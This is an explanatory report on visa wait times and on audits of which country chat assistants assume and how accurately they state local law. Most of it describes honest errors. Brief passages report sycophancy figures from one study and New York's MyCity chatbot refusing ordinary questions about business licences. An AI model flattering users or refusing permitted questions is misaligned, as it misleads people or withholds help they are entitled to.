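The American visitor visa figure covers the wait up to roughly the point where the Schengen and British figures start. Comparing the 21 months for an American visa in Sydney with the Schengen area's 15 days therefore exaggerates the difference, although an applicant in Sydney would probably still get a Schengen visa sooner.

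### When the country of birth decides

For some people who want to settle in the United States, the queue they join depends on where they were born, not where they live or which passport they hold. US law limits how many people can immigrate each year in most family and employment categories. No country, large or small, may normally receive more than 7% of these places, or 25,620 when the overall limit is at its usual 366,000. Applicants normally count towards the limit for their country of birth, so a Canadian citizen who was born in India and lives in Toronto waits in the Indian queue.

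Each applicant has a *priority date*, usually the day when an employer or relative began the process. The State Department publishes a monthly Visa Bulletin with a cut-off date for each category, and separate dates for countries with long queues. The *Visa Bulletin For June 2026* (2026) contains two sets of cut-offs. Only applicants with a priority date before the *final action date* can receive a visa. Those with a priority date before the *date for filing*, which is usually later, should start submitting documents.

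In November 2026, Business Today reported that China's cut-off dates were nearly eight years ahead of India's in two of the main employment categories, EB-2 and EB-3. Suppose, with invented dates, that the cut-off is 1 January 2014 for India and 1 January 2022 for China, and that two engineers at the same company in Texas both have a priority date of 1 June 2018. Only the engineer born in China can receive a green card now, even if the one born in India has lived in Texas longer and USCIS would process both applications equally quickly. The engineer born in India may be able to use her husband's country of birth instead, if he was born elsewhere and immigrates with her.

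The cut-off doesn't predict how long she will wait. Her priority date is almost four and a half years after India's invented cut-off of January 2014, but the cut-off could take ten years to reach it if many people have priority dates in between. The cut-off may also stop moving. BAL reported that the employment-based dates for filing in the November 2026 bulletin were unchanged from the previous month.

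US consulates have indefinitely paused immigrant visas for citizens of 75 countries, according to *US corporate immigration trends* by Envoy Global, a company that sells immigration services. An applicant whose country of birth puts them in a short queue may therefore still be unable to get a visa when their date arrives, because of their citizenship.

### Two guests at one wedding

Suppose Linh in Ho Chi Minh City and Rohan in Mumbai want to attend the same wedding in Chicago on 12 December 2026. Each is a citizen of the country where they live and has never had a US visa. Both pay the fee on 17 August 2026. The State Department's update that day listed the next available interview as 1 month away in Ho Chi Minh City and 14 months away in Mumbai.

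| Step | Linh, Ho Chi Minh City | Rohan, Mumbai |
|---|---|---|
| Pays the fee | 17 August 2026 | 17 August 2026 |
| Wait for an interview | 1 × 30 = 30 days | 14 × 30 = 420 days |
| Interview | 16 September 2026 | 11 October 2027 |
| Has the visa, if it takes two weeks | 30 September 2026 | 25 October 2027 |
| Has the visa, if further checks add eight weeks | 25 November 2026 | 20 December 2027 |

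Only the interview waits are official figures. The two weeks for the decision and the passport's return, and the eight weeks for further checks, are assumptions, although eight weeks falls within Mintz's range.

Linh can get to the wedding in time in both cases, but the checks would leave her only 17 days to spare. If the checks took 11 weeks, she would miss it. Until she has her passport back, she should avoid buying a ticket she can't change.

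Rohan misses the wedding by more than ten months even if everything goes smoothly. In New Delhi, he would have waited nine months for an interview, until about 14 May 2027, which is still far too late. His only realistic chance is an extra slot or an emergency appointment, and embassies and consulates usually reserve emergency appointments for events such as a death in the family or urgent medical treatment.

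### How quickly the figures go out of date

By 21 October, Mumbai's wait had fallen from 14 months to 12, but only because two months had passed. Twelve months from 21 October is 16 October 2027, almost the same day as Rohan's interview, so the end of the queue had hardly moved.

By 24 November, the wait had fallen to 9.5 months, so someone who paid the fee that day could be interviewed on about 5 September 2027. That is five weeks before Rohan, who had paid three months earlier. He would lose the advantage of paying earlier unless he had kept checking for earlier slots.

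Chennai's average wait has changed even more:

- In May 2025, it was 14 months, as Business Today's *US visa wait times as high as 14 months in Indian cities* (2025) reported.
- In September 2025, it fell by 72% within a month, according to BAL (2025).
- In February 2026, it was only 1.5 months, as NDTV's *Applying for a US visa* (2026) reported.
- By August 2026, it was back up to 7 months, and in November it was 6.

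A traveller who relied on the 2025 figure in February would have expected a wait more than nine times too long, and one who relied on the February figure in August would have applied several months too late. Because the wait fell and then rose again, assuming a steady trend would not have corrected an old figure.

Recently published wait times can be out of date. On 14 October 2026, GAO gave Colombia's wait as 597 days, or about 20 months, which was the average for the 2025 financial year. Three days earlier, Martínez (2026) had reported in *Espera para cita de visa gringa en Bogotá llega a siete meses*, an article in the Colombian newspaper La República, that the current wait in Bogotá was seven months. GAO's figure was suitable for studying the State Department's past performance, but a Colombian who used it to plan a trip would have expected a wait almost three times as long as the current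 one.

Esterline's report, current as of 30 June 2026, uses data of very different ages. Its consular waits date from 18 June and its USCIS medians run to 30 April, but its newest monthly count of visas issued is from September 2025. She attributes such gaps to delayed releases by federal agencies, so even the latest official data may describe a queue as it was nine months earlier.

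## Which country do assistants assume when the user names none?

When someone asks a legal or administrative question in English without naming a country, chat assistants mostly compare several countries or answer in general terms. When they answer for one country, it is the United States about four times in five. For questions in Chinese, that country is nearly always China. The most detailed evidence comes from an audit of seven language models, *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026).

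This audit and the related studies show which country a model's answer applies to. None of them asked models how long a permit, licence or visa takes, so any conclusion about waiting times is an inference.

### Sixty topics without a country

Wang and Suresh wrote 60 prompts on subjects whose rules differ between countries, such as income tax, overtime, pensions and complaints about public services. They removed every name of a country, law or agency, along with local terms for institutions. A bilingual researcher wrote each prompt in English and in Mandarin Chinese.

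Four of the models come from American companies: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B. The other three, DeepSeek-Chat and two versions of Qwen, come from Chinese companies. Each model answered every prompt under three conditions:

- no system prompt from the researchers
- a system prompt that asked for a direct and concise answer
- a system prompt that ended "Give only one answer: state your single best response."

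This gives 60 × 7 × 2 × 3 = 2,520 answers. Companies may add hidden instructions to the models they run, so even in the first condition a model may have had instructions.

The prompts are noun phrases, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage", not questions. The closest to permits and licences is "Business registration and licensing process". Another covers environmental impact assessments, which some building projects need before planning permission. None is about building permits, visas or how long a process takes. A noun phrase also reads like a request for an overview, so the models may have compared countries more often than they would when answering a direct question.

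One person fluent in both languages labelled all the answers by hand, without knowing which model had produced them. An answer counted as American if it named the United States or relied on American institutions, such as the federal tax agency. Answers that named several countries without settling on one went into a separate category, as did answers that gave only general principles.

A second coder independently labelled 150 of the answers and agreed with the first on 125 (83.3%). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when coders always agree, was 0.78. It was 0.72 for the simpler question of whether an answer chose one country. Both values are good, but the coders disagreed often enough that a difference of a few percentage points between two models means little.

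### What the models answered

The table gives the percentage of answers in each category. "US" and "Chinese" in the second column refer to where the models' developers are based.

| System prompt | Developers | Language | United States | China | Other country | Several | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | US | English | 29.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 35.0 | 34.6 |
| None | US | Chinese | 0.8 | 42.9 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 48.8 |
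| None | Chinese | English | 16.1 | 7.8 | 1.7 | 61.1 | 13.3 |
| None | Chinese | Chinese | 1.1 | 61.7 | 0.6 | 18.9 | 17.8 |
| Direct and concise | US | English | 30.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 29.2 | 40.0 |
| Direct and concise | US | Chinese | 1.2 | 44.6 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 46.2 |
| Direct and concise | Chinese | English | 18.9 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 26.7 | 52.2 |
| Direct and concise | Chinese | Chinese | 1.7 | 46.1 | 0.6 | 11.7 | 40.0 |
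| One answer only | US | English | 69.6 | 0.8 | 21.2 | 0.8 | 7.5 |
| One answer only | US | Chinese | 0.0 | 58.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 39.6 |
| One answer only | Chinese | English | 81.1 | 0.6 | 8.9 | 0.0 | 9.4 |
| One answer only | Chinese | Chinese | 5.6 | 46.1 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 47.2 |

With no system prompt, the American companies' models assumed the United States in 29.2% of their answers to English prompts. They compared several countries in 35.0% and gave a generic answer in 34.6%. Asking for a direct and concise answer hardly changed how often they assumed the United States, but asking for only one answer raised it a great deal. With that instruction, 74.5% of English answers across all seven models assumed the United States, and 53.3% of Chinese answers assumed China.

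The one-answer instruction affected whether the models chose a single country much more than which country they chose. The counts here are calculated from percentages of the 420 English answers in each condition. With no system prompt, 119 answers were for a single country, and 99 of those (83%) were for the United States. With the one-answer instruction, 383 were for a single country, and 313 of those (82%) were for the United States.

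The average stayed stable because the two groups moved in opposite directions. The US share of single-country answers fell from 96% to 76% among the American companies' models and rose from 63% to 90% among the Chinese companies' models.

A model told to give one answer can state a general principle instead of choosing a country. When the Chinese companies' models received this instruction in Chinese, they answered for China less often than before, and the share of generic answers rose from 17.8% to 47.2%.

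### Differences between the seven models

Wang and Suresh also report how often each model answered for its developer's country. In the next table, this is the share of American answers for the first four models and the share of Chinese answers for the last three.

| Model | Country counted | English prompts | Chinese prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | United States | 53.9% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | United States | 49.4% | 2.2% |
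| Claude Haiku 4.5 | United States | 43.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | United States | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | China | 3.3% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | China | 6.7% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | China | 0.0% | 37.8% |

Each figure combines the three conditions, including the one-answer instruction. Without that instruction, rates for the United States in English would probably be lower. Even so, across the three conditions, Gemini 3 Flash gave American answers more than twice as often as GPT-5.4.

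The language of the prompt matters more than the developer's country. Averaged over the three conditions, the Chinese companies' models gave answers for the United States to 38.7% of English prompts, close to the 42.9% for the American companies' models. An English speaker in Leeds who switches from an American assistant to a Chinese one would therefore still often get American answers.

Under every condition, all seven models answered for the United States more often in English than in Chinese, and for China more often in Chinese than in English. The size of the effect is less certain because seven models are a small sample. With no system prompt, the American companies' models gave American answers 28.3 percentage points more often in English than in Chinese (95% confidence interval 17.1 to 40.4 points).

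### Why a question about weeks may get an American answer

Someone who asks how many weeks a permit takes wants a number, which "it depends on the country" doesn't provide. The question therefore encourages a single answer, much as the one-answer instruction did. For such questions, the 74.5% may be a better guide than the lower rates without a system prompt. This is an inference, because Wang and Suresh's prompts didn't ask for numbers. An assistant could also give a separate range for each of several countries or ask a clarifying question.

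If an assistant gives one estimate, the country it assumes may be hard to spot. Suppose it writes that a permit "usually takes four to eight weeks" and names no country or agency. Under Wang and Suresh's rules, that answer would probably count as generic, yet the range would suit many planning applications in England but not a typical housing permit in San Francisco. An audit that looks for names of institutions could therefore miss many assumptions about location in answers about timelines.

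An assistant that assumes the right country may still give the wrong timeline, because permit times differ so much between American cities. Wang and Suresh labelled only the country, so their results don't show which city or state the models assumed, if any.

For visa questions, an American default could mean two things. If a user asks "How long does a visa take?" without saying where they live or where they are going, an assistant might assume that they want to visit the United States, or that they are an American who wants to travel abroad. Either assumption would produce the wrong answer for someone in Manila who is planning a trip to Paris.

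### Checking the value instead of the wording

Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, collected the correct answers to 44 questions for each of 49 countries and regions, in 12 languages. They then put the questions to 32 models without naming a place and checked which places' correct answers each reply contained. This method can detect the assumed country even when the reply is only a number. For example, if a model replies "911" to a question in Spanish about the emergency number, the answer fits Mexico and the United States but not Spain, which uses 112.

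One of the questions does concern a duration: "What is the mandatory duration of parental leave?" But a law sets that period, so it doesn't depend on how quickly an office processes applications. A correct answer can stay correct for years, whereas a figure for a visa wait can be out of date within a month.

In the 11 languages other than English, half of the answers contained the American value. Some of these matches are coincidences, because countries often share rules. Mor-Lan and colleagues calculated that 26% of the correct local answers were identical to the American one, which leaves an excess of 24 percentage points. The excess ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 42 points for Grok 4.

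This seems to contradict Wang and Suresh, whose Chinese prompts almost never produced an American answer. Much of the difference probably comes from how the two teams counted. Mor-Lan and colleagues counted the American value even when the reply also listed the local one. For example, when they asked in Korean for the international phone code, one model gave the codes for Korea, the United States and Japan. Wang and Suresh would have put that reply in the category for several countries.

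Needless additions of this kind appeared in 17.5% of responses, while American facts replaced the local ones in only 6.5%. The additions waste a reader's time, but a replacement could lead a homeowner in Seoul to plan around an American deadline.

The excess also varied by subject. It was 30 points for questions about the state and country, a category that includes parental leave and emergency numbers, but only 5 points for questions about law. The law category contains only three questions, on jaywalking, paid holidays and pepper spray, which is too few to conclude that the excess is also small for other legal questions, such as those about permits.

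Among English-speaking countries, the United States appeared in the answers more often than even treatment would produce, and South Africa, New Zealand and Australia appeared less often. French answers favoured France over Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and Spanish answers favoured Spain, Mexico, Argentina and the United States over Honduras and Bolivia. Countries with more speakers of the language generally appeared more often, though population explained only about 40% of the variation.

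Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, was used for the checking. Its judgments matched those of human reviewers in 92% of a sample of 80, so the broad pattern is unlikely to be caused by the checking.

### Questions that people really asked

Researchers wrote the prompts for both of these studies. *WILDSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) instead used 3,077 English queries that people had put to chatbots, drawn from collections made between 2023 and 2025. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered the queries. Another model then judged the answers on several criteria, including whether they treated the United States as the default.

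An answer fails this test if the query doesn't indicate a country and the answer presents American institutions, laws or dollar amounts as if they applied everywhere. For example, one user asked whether government agencies hire trainee property appraisers. The answer listed American agencies, including the federal tax authority, and referred the user to the US government's job site.

An answer with American content passes if it has a clear *scope statement*, a sentence naming the place the answer applies to, or if it prompts the user to check local rules. For example, "In the United States, this usually takes six weeks" would pass, while "This usually takes six weeks, and you can appeal to your county board" might fail.

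The models failed in 9.13% of cases without web search and 13.13% with it. These rates are lower than Wang and Suresh's, but the two studies measure different things. Many real queries, such as a request for a list of high-protein foods, have the same answer everywhere. An answer passes if its content is universal, or if the user named another country and the model applied that country's rules.

The failure rate among questions that depend on an unnamed place must therefore be higher than 9%. If a quarter of all questions were of this kind, and they accounted for every failure, their failure rate would be 9.13% ÷ 0.25, or about 37%. The quarter is hypothetical, since Ceron and colleagues don't report the real share. They do report that 247 of the queries, or 8%, were about legal matters.

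People do ask chatbots about visas. Ceron and colleagues grouped a much larger sample of legal queries by theme, and visa documents were one of the main themes. The grouping doesn't show how many of these users asked about waiting times.

Another reason the 9% is only a rough estimate is that people found it hard to agree on what counts as an American default. When two of the researchers independently labelled a sample of answers, their kappa for this criterion was only 0.28. It rose to 0.40 after they discussed their disagreements, while every other criterion with a reported value reached about 0.8 or more. The judging model matched the final human labels in 83% of cases, but this comparison used only 31 cases. The test also covers only American defaults, so an answer that silently applied British rules would pass.

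The comparison with and without search is weaker still. The average rose, but the three models moved in different directions:

| Model | American default without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | about 4% | about 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 10% | about 21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | about 14% | about 9% |

These rates combine the paper's figures for factual and analytical queries, weighted by the number of each. Ceron and colleagues describe the changes for GPT-5.4 and Claude as not significant, but they tested only whether search reduced failures, so their test couldn't have detected an increase. Claude's rate doubled, which is unlikely to be due to chance if the judging model was equally strict in both conditions.

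The paper is also inconsistent about other effects of search. According to the text, search reduces sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but in the table sycophancy rises from 9.01% to 19.11%. Until the researchers resolve this, the figures are weak evidence that search makes American defaults more common, though they are a reason not to assume that search removes them.

### Earlier evidence

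Before these studies, *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) examined which users GPT-4o's default answers suited best. GPT-4o answered queries without any information about the user. Another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, then rated from 1 to 5 how relevant each answer would be to users of different ages, incomes and cultural backgrounds. The answers seemed to best suit people in Western countries, young and middle-aged adults, and people with middle or high incomes.

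People also rated a small sample of 25 queries for each characteristic they checked. Their ratings correlated moderately with the model's for cultural background (0.53) and only weakly for income (0.28). Malaviya and colleagues therefore describe the Western tilt as a possible bias and call for stronger agreement before anyone relies on it. Even a real Western tilt wouldn't establish an American default, because "Western" covers Germany as well as the United States.

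One query in Malaviya and colleagues' collection asks about a duration: "How long will it take for a child to speak with therapy?" The models instructed to list the missing facts generated questions about the child's age, the diagnosis and the frequency of therapy, but none about the country. That omission is reasonable for speech therapy, because the child's condition probably matters more than the place, but a similar list for a permit would need to include the deciding office.

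*Regional Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested ten models between July and September 2024. Each of its 100 prompts offered a choice between two places, or between people from them, with no good reason to prefer either. One prompt asked whether an Israeli or a Mexican company had the friendlier work environment and demanded a one-word answer. A model's score was the share of prompts in which it made a choice, scaled from 0 to 10.

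GPT-3.5 made a choice in 95 of the 100 cases, for a score of 9.5, while the newer GPT-4o scored 5.8. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored lowest, at 2.5, slightly below the older Claude 3 Opus at 3.2. Some newer models thus left more questions open, but newness and size can't fully explain the scores, since Mistral 7B, a small model, scored 2.6 and Llama 3 scored 7.8.

These prompts named both places, so the test can't show which country a model assumes when the user names none. Some models declined to choose even when the user demanded a one-word answer. In contrast, the models Wang and Suresh tested chose a single country in 91% of cases in English when told to give one answer. The two tests used different models and different kinds of questions, so this doesn't mean that newer models have become worse. It may be easier to decline to guess which company is friendlier than to decline to explain how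 pensions work.

### Is the default always American?

Assistants do not always assume the United States. With no system prompt, the models in Wang and Suresh's study chose no single country in 72% of their English answers. In Chinese, they answered for China about half the time and for the United States about 1% of the time. A homeowner in Chicago who asks about permits in Chinese may therefore get an answer that applies in Shanghai.

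The results better support the narrower claim that, when assistants answer an English question for one country without being told which, they usually choose the United States. That is the right country for a user in Ohio, and if most people who ask in English were American, it would be right more often than any other guess. But users elsewhere would get answers for the wrong country, and one sentence stating which country the answer covers would let them notice the mistake.

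Wang and Suresh mention reports of AI tools applying the wrong country's rules. According to a Canadian business magazine, accountants spent part of the 2026 tax season correcting advice from AI tools that had applied US tax rules to Canadians. A guide to employment disputes in the United Kingdom describes chatbots that use law from the wrong country and miss employment tribunal deadlines. These anecdotes don't show how common the problem is, but a wrong permit timeline could cause harm similar to a missed deadline.

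Real questions often contain local terms, such as "building consent", which the researchers kept out of their prompts. None of these studies measures how much such terms help assistants identify the country. Canadians may be especially likely to get answers that assume the United States, because they say "building permit", as Americans do, and a question from Toronto can read like one from Chicago.

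## How accurate are assistants once the place is named?

Assistants can still make errors when the place is named. Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025), in *Place Matters*, put the same 100 legal problems to three language models for Los Angeles, London and Sydney. Lawyers found errors in 45% of the responses for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. The study tested knowledge of the law, not of processing times.

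### One hundred problems in three cities

The problems came from Reddit's r/legaladvice forum. Housing, employment and family matters each made up a quarter, and crime and traffic made up the rest. The researchers shortened each post to a few sentences and removed terms such as "DMV", an American name for a vehicle licensing office. They used the same problems for every place because laws vary too much in size and subject between places to compare directly.

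Each prompt named the city and asked for an answer, the exact legal provision supporting it and a summary of that provision. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which powered popular chatbots in late 2024. Each model received each prompt ten times, and the researchers kept its most frequent response, which gave 100 × 3 × 3 = 900 responses.

Two researchers, both qualified lawyers, compared the summaries with the cited provisions. They called an error minor if the summary was right in most essential respects or the reference was slightly off, and major otherwise. Their agreement on the roughly 200 responses they both labelled was moderate to substantial (kappa = 0.66), so the exact rates are less certain than the broad differences between cities.

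One of the problems was about a duration, namely how long a landlord can keep a tenant's deposit. For Los Angeles, a model correctly answered 21 days but cited the wrong subsection, which counted as a minor error. That error wouldn't have misled someone who only wanted the number of days, so the rates for major errors, in brackets below, are a better guide to how often a user would be misled.

| Model | Los Angeles | London | Sydney |
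|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% (13%) | 58% (40%) | 55% (38%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45% (25%) | 57% (36%) | 65% (46%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48% (34%) | 49% (36%) | 63% (54%) |
| All three | 45% (24%) | 55% (37%) | 61% (46%) |

Every model did best for Los Angeles. The gap was widest for GPT-4o, which made three times as many major errors for London as for Los Angeles.

The table understates Gemini's error rate because the researchers counted a response as free of error when the model claimed that no written law applied. Gemini gave 75 of the 86 such responses. Without them, its overall error rate rises from 53% to 71%, compared with 56% for Claude and 54% for GPT-4o. The rates for the three cities rise to 50%, 61% and 68%, so the differences between the cities remain.

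Only 0.5% of the models' responses cited a law that doesn't exist. Most errors involved a wrong provision or a wrong summary of a real law, so a user who checks only that the cited law exists would miss nearly all of them.

Asking the same question several times is a more useful check. The more often a model repeated the same response word for word, the fewer errors the lawyers found (a rank correlation of −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). The correlation was weaker for GPT-4o, at −0.60, and a model can repeat a wrong answer.

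### Tenants and employees in Sydney

The disadvantage for Sydney depended on the subject. The next table again gives major errors in brackets.

| Subject | Los Angeles | London | Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 55% (29%) | 61% (41%) | 79% (61%) |
| Crime and traffic | 41% (11%) | 55% (37%) | 68% (52%) |
| Family | 43% (28%) | 55% (37%) | 56% (37%) |
| Employment | 43% (28%) | 48% (33%) | 41% (33%) |

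A Sydney employee would have received answers about as accurate as a Los Angeles employee's, but a Sydney tenant's would have been much less accurate. Most Australian employment law is federal, and 39% of the 33 responses that cited the federal Fair Work Act contained an error. Tenancy law is set by the states, and all 32 responses that cited the Residential Tenancies Act of New South Wales, Sydney's state, contained an error.

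Curran and colleagues suspect that models are less accurate on local rules than on national ones, but two laws are too few to establish this, and the results for the other cities don't fit it well. The responses for Los Angeles relied mostly on California's state codes, yet they contained fewer errors than those for London, which often cited national laws. If the suspicion is correct, assistants may be less reliable on building permits, which often depend on state and city rules.

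How a place organises its laws may also affect accuracy. The models cited 37 different laws for Los Angeles, 62 for Sydney and 78 for London. California puts most of its family law into one code, whereas a London family dispute can involve several acts, which gives a model more chances to cite the wrong one.

### Do newer models do better?

Developers have since replaced all three models. The closest newer test, *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), compared the laws of China, California and Germany. The models it tested chose from given answers instead of writing their own, so it doesn't repeat *Place Matters*.

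In the simplest task, the question named one place and the model chose an answer. In the hardest, the model had to match each of the three places to the right legal conclusion from a list, given one set of facts. For example, if a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership, the contract may depend on the guardian's approval under Chinese law, while the minor may be able to cancel it under California law.

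| Model | China | California | Germany | All three places matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.7% | 43.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7% | 98.7% | 97.4% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.5% | 71.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.1% | 85.7% | 72.7% | 30.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 97.4% | 96.1% | 27.6% |

When the question named one place, the differences in accuracy between places almost disappeared for the strongest models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro still did much worse for Germany than for China.

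These scores are probably too favourable. Before a question entered the test, three other models had to agree on both the answer and the supporting law. Two of them, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, are close predecessors of models in the table. The filter removed many of the questions that models disagree on, and those are likely to be the hard ones.

The matching task is harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues conclude that models have often learned the right rules but attach them to the wrong places. If so, an assistant asked whether a permit takes longer in Munich or San Diego might swap the two answers. But GPT-5.6 matched each of the three places correctly in only 47% to 51% of cases and all three in 44%, so its errors mostly occurred together. This could mean that it misunderstood some tasks altogether rather than confusing two legal systems.

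Citations remained weak even when the question named only one place. GPT-5.6 scored 60 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both wrong and missing citations. *Place Matters* checked the exact provision, and by that standard many of GPT-5.6's correct answers might still count as errors.

### When the model has to write the answer

Multiple-choice tests can greatly overstate how well a model knows a country's law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,042 questions without internet access. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on the multiple-choice questions, at 90.5% correct. On the questions that required a written answer, no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness. That score rates how well an answer agrees with an expert's, so 0.45 doesn't mean that 45% of the answers were right.

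Only about half of the legal rules the models cited were correct. Their written answers usually sounded relevant, but models with more relevant answers tended to be less accurate (rank correlation of −0.46). A reader without legal training would find these errors hard to spot.

The models did better on questions of medium difficulty than on the easiest ones. The easiest included questions about which authority is responsible for a matter, which anyone must know before looking up a processing time. The test covered only one country, so it can't show whether the models know Colombian law less well than American law.

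In *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, Alrajeh (2026) compared two places, though with smaller or free models. She asked the models which article of a data protection law covers a given matter, using either the European Union's GDPR or its newer Saudi counterpart. They named the right article for 94% to 100% of the European questions but only 7% to 40% of the Saudi ones. They could have answered that they were unsure, but for the Saudi law they mostly named a wrong article.

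Asking in Arabic instead of English made no consistent difference to how well the models knew a law named in the question, so a user in Riyadh would gain little by switching to English. Wang and Suresh found that the language of a question does, however, strongly affect which country an assistant assumes.

The models' confidence ratings didn't help identify errors either, since they were 0.8 or higher out of 1 in 91% of the cases where the models cited a wrong article. The study is small because usage limits cut the planned 720 responses to 372, only 55 of them from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gap between the two laws is too large to be due to the small sample, but it may be narrower for the strongest current models.

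### Earlier tests of factual knowledge

Models' accuracy also differed between countries on simpler facts. In *WorldBench* (2024), Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi asked models the same questions, such as population size, about different countries. According to Curran and colleagues, the models were consistently less accurate about countries in sub-Saharan Africa than about North America. Alrajeh's results suggest that such gaps persisted in some models used in 2026, at least for law.

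In *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024) asked models to rate places around the world from 0.0 to 9.9 on features such as temperature and population density. The ratings put places in roughly the right order, with a rank correlation of up to 0.89 for temperature. But on subjective qualities such as intelligence, the models tended to rate poorer regions lower. Getting the order right is easier than giving an accurate figure. A model might correctly rank Mumbai's visa wait as longer than Seoul's and still be wrong by many months about the wait in Mumbai.

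### Legal deadlines and actual waits

A statutory time limit is the kind of fact these legal tests cover, but knowing the law isn't enough to estimate an actual wait. Without a current source, assistants are probably less accurate about waits than about legal deadlines, though none of these studies measured the difference.

### Questions from international students

*Domain-Grounded Evaluation of LLMs in International StudentKnowledge* (Daitx and Amar, 2025) comes closer to visa questions. It reports tests of models on admissions, visas, scholarships, finances and timelines. Both authors work for ApplyBoard, a company that helps students apply to study abroad, partly through recruitment agents. The company has a commercial interest in how well general chatbots advise its customers. It supplied the questions from its own advising work, and its help articles formed part of the reference material.

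Another language model graded each answer as correct, partial or wrong. An answer about visa-free entry to two countries, for example, would count as partial if it was right about one and outdated about the other. For topics that rarely change, such as the usual documents for a study permit, the model judged the answer without reference material. For rules that change or depend on the country, it compared the answer with a dated set of government pages, university requirements and ApplyBoard articles.

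Daitx and Amar placed GPT-5 and o4-mini in the top group for accuracy. They also measured how closely the answers followed the reference material. The table gives some of these results on a scale from 0 to 1. "Thinking" means the model worked through the problem in steps before answering.

| Model | Faithfulness to the references (higher is better) | Relevance to the question (higher is better) | Unsupported statements (lower is better) |
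|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5 thinking | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.29 |

A typical error was adding a plausible requirement that wasn't in the references. A student might then spend weeks obtaining a document they don't need. Relevant answers can still contain such errors. GPT-OSS 20B had one of the highest scores for relevance but the lowest for faithfulness.

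However, which model looks safer depends on the measure. GPT-5 thinking did worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash on faithfulness but better on the count of unsupported statements, even though both measures are meant to detect claims without support.

The study doesn't report how many questions it used, so small differences between models may be due to chance. It also doesn't break the results down by subject or destination, so it can't show whether the models were worse on timelines than on scholarships, or better on Canada than on Australia.

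### Travellers stopped at the airport

Several people have blamed a chatbot for a failed trip or bad official advice. The best-known cases concern what the rules required, not how long a decision took. They also can't be used to calculate an error rate, because people rarely report a chatbot's correct answers.

Mark Pollard, an Australian marketing strategist, missed a conference after ChatGPT wrongly told him he didn't need a visa, according to the OECD's *ChatGPT visa error strands Australian author at airport*, an entry in a database of AI incidents. The entry places him at a Chilean airport, but an AI system wrote its summary, so it is weak evidence for the details. It also omits his exact question, which matters because an answer that was wrong for an Australian could have been right for a traveller with another passport.

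In August 2025, the Spanish influencer Mery Caldass and her partner couldn't board their flight to Puerto Rico, a US territory. The Olive Press' *Don't trust ChatGPT* (2025) reported that she had asked ChatGPT whether they needed a visa and it had said no. That was correct, but as NDTV pointed out, travellers who don't need a visa can still face other requirements. Spaniards need an ESTA, an online travel authorisation.

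VisasNews' *ChatGPT gives wrong visa info, couple’s vacation falls apart* reports that some viewers of her tearful video defended ChatGPT, saying she may simply have asked the wrong question. An accuracy test that checked only whether a visa was necessary would have marked the answer correct. For the couple, lacking the authorisation mattered as much as lacking a visa would have. However, View from the Wing's *Travel Influencer Asked ChatGPT If She Needed A Visa* described her travel as not too disrupted.

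### A chatbot built for one city

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 to help business owners with the city's rules, so the place was never in doubt. *New York City’s AI chatbot* (Offenhartz, 2024) reported that the chatbot still wrongly suggested an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reported that it also got the minimum wage wrong and told businesses they could refuse cash.

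The city improved some answers and added warnings, but problems remained almost two years after the chatbot's launch. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the chatbot failed to answer questions about business licences, replying that it only knew about New York City government. When the auditors asked about business waste, they got a similar refusal the first time and a detailed answer the second. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the response.

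The city claimed that more than 95% of the answers were accurate. The auditors objected that it had divided by the number of prompts it recorded rather than the number of questions people asked. They calculated an accuracy rate of 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025, but they used the city's own data, which they considered unreliable.

In July and August 2025, 50 of the 70 people who rated an answer gave it a thumbs down. These ratings don't resolve the dispute, because people asked more than 2,200 questions and those who were dissatisfied may have been more likely to leave a rating.

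Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who inherited the chatbot from the previous administration, called it "functionally unusable" in January 2026. By 4 February, the city had taken it down and was directing visitors to its main website. City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) confirmed in July that it was gone.

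## Why would heavily documented places dominate the answers?

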